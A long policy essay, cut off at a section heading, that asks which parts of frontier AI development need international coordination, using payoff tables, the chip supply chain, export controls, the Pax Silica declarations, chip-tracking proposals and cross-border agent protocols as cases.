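# Which parts of frontier AI development need international coordination, and whether safety rules can be attached to them

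## What it means for an activity to need international coordination

An international telephone call works only if the equipment at both ends uses compatible signalling. If one country's exchanges send the dialled number in a form that the other country's exchanges cannot read, the call fails, however good each national network is. Countries don't need to coordinate their speed limits in this way. France can set a limit for its own roads, enforce it and get nearly all of the benefit, whatever limits Germany and Spain choose. Drivers who cross the border have to adjust to a new limit, but there is little other international effect.

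For two centuries, states have created international organisations for activities that, like telephone service, need international coordination. Thompson and Snidal recount that as economic activity spread over a wider area, the states along the Rhine founded a commission for navigation in 1815, and the International Telegraphic Union followed in 1865.

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Companies often build them in one country and offer them in others, and they can do harm far from where they were trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists four problems that are harder to handle without strong international coordination: harms that cross borders, firms that relocate to escape strict rules, uneven capacity to govern, and incompatible national standards. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* (Dennis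 et al., 2024) uses the same four to rank policy areas. Only the problem of incompatible standards is much like the telephone call. The safety report leaves open "whether and where international coordination is required", which it calls an ongoing challenge.

Whether an activity needs international coordination matters for safety rules. Countries keep their telephone networks compatible because they want to make calls, so no inspector has to enforce it. They have no similar incentive to keep a promise to restrain their own AI programmes.

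### Functional need

An activity has a functional need for international coordination if it fails, or loses most of its value, when parties in other countries do not act compatibly. The parties can be governments, firms or engineers. They do not have to act identically. For example, two telephone networks with different internal equipment can still connect if a converter at the border translates between them.

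Whether an activity needs international coordination depends heavily on how the activity is described. *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990) gives the example of the language used in air traffic control. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), every flight control centre must have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who do not speak the local language. A pilot who never leaves French airspace can fly safely with French alone. So flying between countries requires an internationally shared language, but flying in general does not.

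An activity's description can also make its need for coordination trivial. An activity defined as "internationally agreed safety testing" needs international agreement by definition. To exclude such cases, the activity has to be something that people want for its own sake, such as talking to a relative abroad or landing a plane in Madrid.

The phrase "most of its value" is also open to judgement. A country cut off from foreign telephone networks would keep its domestic calls. Those may be most of a large country's traffic, but a small trading state might find the loss crippling. The need for coordination is therefore a matter of degree and can differ between members of the same network. A member that needs the network less can more credibly threaten to leave it.

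The existence of an international body is weak evidence that anyone needed it. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) reviews research on international regimes, which are roughly the agreed rules for one field of international relations. It repeats a warning from the political scientist Robert Keohane that an institution may have arisen by accident, even if scholars are tempted to conclude that it arose because of the function it serves.

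### Useful coordination, cross-border harm and global risk

Much coordination is useful but not necessary. Two countries that share methods for testing AI models may both test better, but each would keep testing if the other stopped sharing. Researchers in this field use the word "coordination" loosely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) defines it as acknowledging shared viewpoints, or agreeing to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Its example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 nations and the EU signed. Coordination in that sense can happen without any functional need for it, since each signatory acts on its own and can continue if another stops.

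When coordination is useful but not necessary, its benefits also have to outweigh its drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several, including constraints on sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiments, and long negotiations between countries with divergent priorities. A government may weigh these and reasonably decline. If an activity needs coordination, as an international telephone call does, declining means giving up the activity.

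Harm that crosses a border is easier to mistake for a functional need, because in both cases what one country does matters to another. If a factory dumps waste into a river just above a border, the people downstream suffer and would like a treaty. But the factory can run without their agreement, and it saves money by not treating its waste. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the activity or country that causes it. Abbott and Snidal (2000) distinguish two kinds in *International "Standards" and International Governance*. Ordinary externalities such as pollution create a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by breaking a rule that both would like to see kept. Network externalities arise when a product gains value as other people adopt compatible ones, which creates a coordination problem.

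Arguments for governing AI internationally often start from the first sort. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a web page by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues for it partly on the grounds that risks and harms from AI are "transboundary". That may be a good reason for a treaty, but, as in the river case, it gives the likely victims a much stronger motive to negotiate than it gives the source of the harm.

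An activity can endanger the whole world without needing international coordination to work. The refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer endangered people on every continent, but a refrigerator cooled food just as well whatever chemical the neighbouring country used. How far a danger reaches is also a poor guide to how many countries must act to reduce it. A country that has the only source can remove the risk alone, but if thirty countries have sources, all thirty may have to agree, and each may prefer to leave the work to the others.

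Agreements about harms and risks are no less important, and may well be more so, because other countries have few ways to stop a country that can do something dangerous without foreign partners. The difference is in what keeps countries in an agreement after they sign it, which a little game theory helps explain.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two countries must choose a technical standard, A or B, for equipment that has to connect across their border. Country 1's firms already build to A, and Country 2's firms build to B. Each cell gives Country 1's payoff first and Country 2's second.

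| | Country 2 uses A | Country 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Country 1 uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Mismatched equipment is useless to both sides, so each would rather adopt the other's standard than fail to connect. This is a coordination problem because each party wants to match the other and, once they match, gains nothing by switching alone. The parties also have a distributional conflict, meaning they disagree over which common arrangement to adopt, because several would work and each favours a different party.

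An agreement on A would last because neither country gains by switching on its own. Country 2 gets 2, one less than it would get if both used B. But if it switches to B by itself, the equipment no longer connects and its payoff drops to 0. Country 1 gets 3, so it has even less reason to switch. The same is true of an agreement on B, with the roles reversed. Either agreement holds without inspectors or fines, because a country that leaves will automatically get less.

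Reaching an agreement is harder. If the two choose without knowing each other's choice, and each picks its own preferred standard 60 per cent of the time, they end up with different standards 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). Their average payoff is then 1.2 each, less than the 2 either would get by accepting the other's standard.

Restraint works differently. Suppose the same two countries agree to limit a profitable but dangerous activity, and each decides in private whether to comply.

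| | Country 2 keeps the limit | Country 2 breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 breaks it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Country 2 keeps the limit, Country 1 gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. If Country 2 breaks it, Country 1 gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Country 1 gets one point more by breaking the limit in either case, and the same is true for Country 2. Both therefore break it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a cooperation problem. In a cooperation problem, all parties gain from mutual restraint, but each gains more by breaking it while the others comply.

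Signing an agreement doesn't change these payoffs. Somebody has to detect breaches and penalize them. A penalty of 2 points would be enough, because it would cut the reward for breaking the limit from 4 to 2. But if inspectors catch only one breach in three, the expected penalty falls to about 0.67 and the expected reward rises to about 3.33, which makes breaking the limit the better choice again.

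If the countries face the same choice every year, each can help deter cheating by threatening to abandon the limit for good once the other has broken it. A country that cheats then gains 1 point this year and loses 2 in every later year, so the threat works on any country that values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. Slow detection weakens the threat. If a breach stays hidden for five years, that minimum rises from a third to about four fifths. This helps to explain why, as Hasenclever and colleagues describe, regimes for prisoner's dilemmas tend to be formal and often involve organisations that collect information on compliance, while regimes for coordination can largely do without either.

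### Where the distinction comes from, and its limits

Political scientists worked out this contrast in the 1980s. In a 1982 article, Stein distinguished dilemmas of common interests, which call for collaboration and policing, from dilemmas of common aversions, which call only for coordination. The first group includes the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union and the International Coffee Agreement, which had elaborate monitoring of market shares. Western Europe's common railway gauge belongs to the second. A government that cheats on an arms limit hides it, whereas one that abandons a shared standard does so openly, accepting a loss to push the others towards a standard it prefers.

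*Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (Snidal, 1985) argues that scholars were wrong to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only model of collective action, because some problems between states have very different properties. *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) makes a similar distinction for environmental treaties. It uses simple game models to show that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

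Agreement can be harder than "relatively easy" suggests, because somebody ends up on the standard they like less. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, studied broadcasting, the division of the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. States in these fields argued mainly over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, and much less over cheating. The frontier is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. In the first table, agreement on A and agreement on B both lie on it. Which arrangement won depended mainly on relative bargaining power. New technologies shifted that power and reopened old settlements. Where power was very lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, no regime formed and the stronger states did as they pleased.

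Krasner still concluded that common rules mattered, because all parties would have been worse off without them. For AI, his finding suggests that a functional need may bring countries to a single standard but won't by itself make that standard safe. The standard's content will probably reflect what the strongest parties want.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to sorting problems into two types. Almost any treaty can take many forms, so states must first bargain over which one to adopt. In most cases, they must then monitor and enforce the agreement. Only a very few agreements, such as air traffic control guidelines, may be largely self-enforcing.

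The two stages also interact, because states that expect to deal with each other for a long time are more willing to keep an agreement but also more willing to hold out for better terms. In the first table, Country 2 earns 2 points a year under A, so accepting A at once earns it 40 points over twenty years. If it refuses to connect for six years and Country 1 then gives way, it earns 3 points a year for the remaining fourteen years, or 42. Over two years, Country 2 cannot gain by holding out, because losing even one year leaves it with 3 points instead of 4.

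Fearon's objection seems right about whole treaties but weaker against single provisions. The same treaty may contain a common message format, which the parties will follow without enforcement, and a promise not to read other people's messages, which needs enforcement.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI development as a collective-action failure among a large and growing number of players, structurally harder to solve than past arms control over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The paper is about systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence, and it assumes that without adequate safety measures these pose existential risks that no country can escape. Given those assumptions, the prisoner's dilemma is a reasonable model for restraint in building such systems, but it is a poor model for choosing the format in which two companies' AI systems exchange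 messages.

Both tables also assume that each country cares only about its own payoff. Stein points out that parties seeking relative advantage have no common interests. If the first table showed each country's lead over the other, agreement on A would give Country 1 a lead of 1 and Country 2 a deficit of 1, while a mismatch would leave them level. Country 2 would then prefer no connection to using A, and Country 1 would prefer no connection to using B. Governments that see a technology purely as a contest may refuse even a standard that would benefit both.

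### Four questions to ask of each activity

The definition and the two tables yield a test that applies to any part of AI development, from chip supply to incident reports.

1. Does the activity stop, or lose most of its value, without a foreign counterpart? An international call does and a speed limit does not. The evidence has to be about what happens when the counterpart is missing. A treaty or a committee on the subject proves little.

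2. Must governments agree, or do firms suffice? Telephone companies can settle a signalling format between their engineers, but only a government can open its airspace. Abbott and Snidal trace different mixes of private and state governance to differences in the standard-setting problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the case for private bodies, on the ground that they operate across borders more readily than governments do. For safety rules this is a mixed blessing, since an arrangement that firms can run by themselves gives governments no obvious occasion to add a rule.

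3. How many countries does it take? A call needs two. In a coordination problem, numbers usually help: a country that abandons a standard shared by fifty loses forty-nine partners. In a cooperation problem each new party is one more possible cheat, though leaving a capable country out may defeat the purpose.

4. Would anyone gain by deviating once an agreement exists? If so, the agreement needs monitoring and enforcement. The question applies to each provision separately, and the answer is often a judgement, because nobody can observe the payoffs directly. Fearon complained that the theory gives no guidance on how to assign them, and that most of the argument ends up there.

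### Attaching a safety rule

Many safety rules require restraint, and a party can gain by breaking them quietly. Piggybacking means attaching such a rule to a host arrangement, which is a network, standard or supply relationship that the parties already find useful, so that they accept the rule to keep their access. In the example above, a country gains 1 point by breaking a limit that the other keeps (4 instead of 3), but it ends up 1 point worse off if it also loses access to a network worth 2. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed a similar approach for AI, drawing on international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime. Jurisdictions would seek certification against minimum safety standards, and states could refuse to export specialised hardware and other AI inputs to those without it. The example assumes that others notice the breach, that they are willing to cut off a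 partner they also profit from, and that the offender has no good outside option, meaning its best alternative if it leaves the arrangement or loses access. The histories of radio, aviation and finance can help show whether existing networks have supported safety rules under these conditions.

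## The chip supply chain

No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. Developers train frontier models on accelerators, which are chips that carry out many calculations at once. A large data centre links many thousands of them. Nvidia, an American company, is the biggest designer of accelerators. It relies on a Taiwanese manufacturer, which relies on Dutch machines and on memory made mostly in South Korea.

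### From design to data centre

The table lists the companies outside China that can do each step for a leading accelerator.

| Step | Companies | Based in |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Roughly half a dozen, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom | Mostly the United States |
| Building the most advanced lithography machines | One: ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabricating the chip | Three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
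| Making high-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging processor and memory together | A handful, led by TSMC | Mostly Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
| Running the data centre | Dozens | Many countries |

Nvidia's engineers design a chip by laying out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the design to TSMC, which uses light to print it onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer. This printing is called lithography, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML sells machines that print with this light. The machines produce it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and they focus it with mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

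A processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory eases this problem by placing stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. In the packaging step, TSMC or a contractor mounts the processor and the stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers, which operators can install anywhere with enough electricity.

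TSMC makes nearly all leading AI accelerators. Samsung and Intel are the only other possible manufacturers, and switching to either means redoing much of a chip's design because each company's process is different. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the chain with nuclear technology. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restrict nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield argues that this makes AI easier to govern, since regulators could concentrate on a few very large companies. This concentration also makes the supply fragile, because an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could cut off leading chips for nearly everyone.

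### How much coordination the chain needs

Making leading chips requires international coordination because no country has every step at home. The United States comes closest, with Nvidia, Intel and Micron, but no American company builds extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Netherlands builds them but has no factory that could use them to make an accelerator.

The chip supply chain can keep working for a while after cooperation ends, whereas a telephone call fails at once. If ASML stopped dealing with TSMC, the machines already in Taiwan would keep running until they needed parts or repairs, and data centres would go on using the chips they had. A country that withholds chips therefore has more power over the models its customers want to build in two years than over those they run today.

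The chip supply chain mostly works without agreements between governments. ASML sells machines to TSMC under one contract, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia under another, and the companies' engineers settle the technical details. Governments only have to not block this trade, whereas an international flight requires a government to open its airspace.

Only half a dozen places do the essential work in the chip supply chain: the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan (specialised materials and equipment) and Germany (optics). Nearly every other country is a customer. China is a partial exception. It does not perform the most advanced steps, but its market power in critical minerals and rare earths gives it a way to disrupt the chain, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*.

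Producing chips together is close to a coordination problem, because neither ASML nor TSMC gains by breaking off a profitable trade. They don't need an inspector to keep them trading. When a government wants sales to stop, suppliers face a cooperation problem, because any supplier that keeps selling picks up the orders that the others turn down.

### Export controls

Governments have mainly added restrictions. An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States uses these controls to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

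An export control does little if another country can supply the same thing. Suppose two countries each have a company that sells an equally good chipmaking machine for $10 million. If one government bans sales to China, the Chinese buyer orders from the other country. The first company loses a $10 million sale to its competitor, and the buyer is barely delayed. Even if both governments would like China to go without the machine, each has a commercial reason to let its own company make the sale if the other bans it. The United States had this problem after it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japanese and Dutch companies could keep selling much of their own equipment there until their governments introduced controls in 2023.

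When a product has only one supplier, that supplier's government can restrict exports without help from other countries. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and no Japanese or American company could supply them instead. Chinese chipmakers have had to print fine patterns with older machines in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips.

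Washington can also regulate companies in other countries directly. Under its foreign direct product rules, a company abroad may need an American licence to ship a product made with American technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, added to these rules in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted that the changes brought high-bandwidth memory under control, while an exception allowed limited exports to less advanced factories. Two of the three leading makers of that memory are South Korean, so an American rule now governs much of what Korean companies may sell to China. These rules can substitute for an agreement between governments as long as foreign companies need American tools, but they also give those companies a reason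 to find non-American ones.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the US State Department tried to bring the governments along the chip supply chain into one group, called Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed it. Hudson Institute (2026), an American think tank, lists the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom as signing the founding declaration on 12 December, with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joining later. NE Global also lists the Netherlands and the Emirates as first signatories, but it is probably wrong about the Netherlands, which Helberg announced as a new member the following June. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, attended as a guest.

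The signatories declared they would reduce "coercive dependencies", give trusted partners access to AI technology and coordinate the enforcement of their own policies for protecting it. Helberg presented this as cooperation among members rather than a penalty for outsiders such as China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. The signatories hoped to work together on frontier models, among other technologies, but made no commitment to test those models or limit what they can do.

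At a second summit in Washington in June 2026, Helberg said that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined the group, and that five more countries would sign that week. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports a new total of 22 signatories, while The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports 24 members.

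The June summit also produced a declaration about regulation, which 35 countries signed. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI. Helberg told the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has posted what appears to be the text, in which the signatories aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". India had already agreed to nearly the same words in February. Lokmat Times reported that it signed them on the day it joined Pax Silica, in a joint statement with the United States that was an addendum to the founding declaration.

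This looks like piggybacking in the opposite direction from what safety advocates have in mind. A supply relationship that countries value for its chips and investment became the occasion for them to endorse light regulation. The attachment was loose, though. More countries signed the June declaration than belonged to Pax Silica, so signing was evidently not just a condition of membership, and the text is about shared desires and aims. A government that later passed a strict AI law would probably displease the United States, but it would not break a treaty.

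The United States supported some restrictions. That same month, its Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to The National. A State Department representative saw no contradiction between protecting critical technologies and seeking American dominance in them. The American position was roughly that governments should control who gets the technology but be much more reluctant to control how companies build it.

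A third text followed on 15 November 2026, when ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology, including materials, software and manufacturing skills, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems.

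The signatories also proposed five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI across the economy
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The official titles use "super intelligence", which an executive order has made the US government's term for AI in general. The group on security and resilience could in principle take up the safety of frontier models, but the declaration emphasizes theft, hostile control and disruption.

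None of this is binding in the way a treaty would be. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the San Francisco text as political cooperation that creates no automatic trade bans and leaves any specific measures for the participants to decide later. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written before the San Francisco text, relays criticism of the initiative as non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible outcomes. Bean still considers it the group best placed to achieve its aims.

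Pax Silica's membership matters more than its wording. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan was among the ten in San Francisco, although ASML and TSMC perform the two steps that are hardest to replace. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) reports that Helberg told the Financial Times the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign the following week. Chips had been moving between all these places for decades without any declaration, which is fairly good evidence that production doesn't depend on Pax Silica. The group might add joint restrictions, for which governments do need each other.

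*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

### China's attempt to do without

China is the best test of how much a country needs the international chip supply chain, because it has the motive and the resources to build a separate one. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI accelerators, and Chinese factories make them.

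In December 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This work is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Inference is easier to spread over many weaker chips than training is, because separate users' requests don't have to wait for one another.

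Scale is a bigger difficulty. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

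If all else were equal, a training run that takes three months in Tennessee would take about three and a half years in Horinger, at 7 per cent of the capacity. All else is rarely equal, since a company can split a run between several sites or find a training method that needs less compute. The estimate also compares two sites, not two countries. But it suggests that a country cut off from the international chain can still have AI chips, though many fewer.

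Chinese companies have also rented compute abroad. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet, so the chips never entered China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Chinese companies training models this way and says billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres they used. Smugglers brought other restricted chips into China. A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that China can do without foreign chips, unless its developer shows which chips it used for training.

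The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this renting on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere that provides significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

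Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also concerns chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foreign factories and packagers must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under the controls, and that they now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

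This rule faces a new form of the matching problem. Malaysia makes no leading accelerators, but it can undo a control on them by hosting the data centres that use them, and it earns money if it does. To deter this, the bureau will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the American export system. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before the rule put it on the list of risky destinations, so joining the coalition evidently did not exempt it.

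The rule came out three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. China condemned it as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the meeting, though the two leaders had agreed earlier in the year to improve communication about AI risks.

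### Attaching safety conditions to chips

None of these controls depends on how safely a company builds AI. American companies can buy accelerators freely and Chinese companies need a licence, however carefully they test their models. Several proposals would make access depend on safety as well, starting with ways to find out where the chips are and what they are used for.

#### Chip registries

In a registry, each advanced chip gets a unique number at the factory, and every seller records who bought it. Belfield proposes this as the first phase of a plan. In the second phase, inspectors trace the chain of custody and visit data centres at random to check that the chips are still there.

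Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector who asks to see 50 chips, chosen at random from the register, has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the owner has sold only 50, the chance falls to about 22 per cent. Audits are therefore good at catching diversion on the scale that a frontier training run requires, but often miss smaller sales.

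Confirming that an owner still has all its chips does not show how it is using them. To check this, Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit (2023) in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

The November 2026 rule requires exporters, foreign factories and data centres to investigate their customers, but the bureau's summary of the rule includes no register of individual chips. The closest thing to a register in Pax Silica is Pax Pass, a pilot scheme in Panama for checking and speeding up shipments of AI goods. Bean suggests that its real-time cargo tracking could help enforce export controls. The tracking would follow a chip to port, which would help against smuggling but would not show who uses the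 chip afterwards.

#### Location verification

A chip can also help prove where it is. In the most common design, the chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot read. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres, since the signal had to go there and back.

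The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Beijing is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. An owner who claimed the chip was in a Singapore data centre could not fake a 10-millisecond reply without extracting the key, and how hard that is depends on how well the chip is engineered to resist it.

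The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule relies mainly on licences, customer checks and reporting instead. Location checks would be of limited use against the practice that the rule addresses. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips are where the seller said they would be. The regulator needs to know who is using them remotely, and only the data centre's own records can show that.

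#### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's larger plan would make a country's access to advanced chips depend on its safety rules. It has three layers. First, each country requires its own companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, assess the risks, secure the model against theft and share the results of safety tests. Second, a new International AI Agency checks that these national systems meet a common standard, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear safeguards. Third, under a Secure Chips Agreement, exporting states refuse to send advanced chips to any country the agency has not certified.

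A country that wanted 50,000 accelerators for a new data centre would have to pass the necessary laws, admit the agency's inspectors and receive a certificate before Nvidia could ship them. If it later stopped enforcing those laws, it would keep the chips it had but get no more. This scheme is close to that of Trager and colleagues but gives more detail about the hardware. Belfield also points out that governments could apply the same pressure at home, by requiring a company to accept oversight before it can gather enough chips for a frontier run.

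The Secure Chips Agreement is a proposal with no legal force, and the International AI Agency it depends on does not exist. Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades.

Exporters would also have to cooperate with one another, since each could gain sales by supplying a country without a certificate. This is much easier to manage than in most industries because the supply chain is concentrated. Only a few governments have to keep enforcing the rule, and at the lithography step a single one can stop the production of new capacity. But the rule would therefore last only as long as those governments wanted it, and several of them have just signed a declaration in favour of lighter regulation.

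Belfield also acknowledges that the plan depends on the best models continuing to need enormous numbers of advanced chips. If better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with far fewer chips, or if developers learn to train across many small sites, withholding chips becomes much less effective.

### Would conditions speed up rival supply chains?

The main objection to all of this is that it encourages the excluded country to build its own supply chain. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to settle for Huawei's. Once it can't, Huawei gains a guaranteed customer, and with it the revenue and experience to improve its next chip. DeepSeek's work to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips is the sort of investment a company makes when it doubts its future supply. If the effort succeeds, China will have a better alternative to foreign chips, and conditions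 attached to those chips will have little effect on it.

How much the controls have encouraged Chinese chipmaking depends on what China would have done without them. Its government was spending heavily on domestic chipmaking years before the 2022 controls, so at least part of the effort would have happened anyway. The controls have also slowed that effort by keeping extreme ultraviolet machines out of Chinese factories. The Horinger estimate suggests that, up to November 2026, the controls had slowed Chinese chipmaking more than they had encouraged it, but the estimate covers only one point in time, and China could still close the gap.

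The objection seems stronger against bans than against conditions. China cannot do anything to satisfy a control that applies to companies because they are Chinese, so building its own chips is the only sensible response. If China could meet a safety condition, it would also have the option of accepting inspection and continuing to buy chips. That option would be attractive only if Beijing believed the chips would arrive once it complied, and each American control unrelated to safety makes this harder to believe. The governments with the most power to attach a safety rule to chips are already using that power for other purposes, and they would probably have to give up some of those uses to make the offer credible.

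## AI agents that must work with one another across borders

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools and exchanging messages with other systems. Agents that belong to different companies need a protocol, which is a shared set of rules for the form and order of messages. If the companies are in different countries, the protocol has to work in both. When two agents can't read each other's messages, their exchange fails at once, whereas a country that loses access to foreign chips can keep using the ones it has. Of all the parts of frontier AI development, this one looks most like telephone service, which also needs compatible equipment at both ends.

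### An order from Stuttgart to Ningbo

Suppose a bicycle maker in Stuttgart wants 2,000 brake sets for no more than €40,000 and has an AI agent buy them. A factory in Ningbo sells through its own agent. The German agent uses Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google launched in April 2025. The Chinese agent follows GB/Z 185-2026, a series of national standards for connecting agents that China published in June 2026.

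The German agent first has to find the factory's agent. With A2A, a seller publishes an agent card describing what its agent can do and how to reach it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Under the Chinese standards, sellers instead register their agents' descriptions with a discovery service. An agent that searches only for A2A cards won't find the factory's agent, though someone in Stuttgart could enter its address manually.

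Each agent then needs to verify the other's identity. Since March 2026, A2A has let a company sign its agent card with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the card is genuine and unaltered. The Chinese standards rely on identity codes. *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a guide from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), explains that a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it and issues a code and credentials. Two agents must authenticate each other before any interaction. The German agent has a valid signature but no code, so the factory's agent has to end the exchange.

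If the bicycle maker obtains a code, its agent must still show that it may spend €40,000 of the company's money. Websites often handle permissions with a system called OAuth, in which a server issues a token that specifies what the holder may do. A W3C Community Group, an open discussion group at the web's main standards organisation, points out in a paper that OAuth relies on a server both sides recognise. Agents from platforms that have never dealt with each other may not have one.

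A careless conversion between formats can also change the quantity ordered. If one format counts single brake sets and the other counts boxes of ten, 2,000 sets can become 20,000. An order takes weeks to fill, so the agents also need shared names for its stages, such as accepted, delayed and complete.

Google and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol, which handles the buyer's authorisation. If the factory's agent can't read that authorisation, somebody in Stuttgart has to make an ordinary bank transfer. The buyer and the factory also need a record of what their agents agreed. Incompatible records won't stop the order, but they will make it much harder to settle a dispute over whether the buyer ordered 2,000 sets or 20,000.

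### Who runs MCP and A2A

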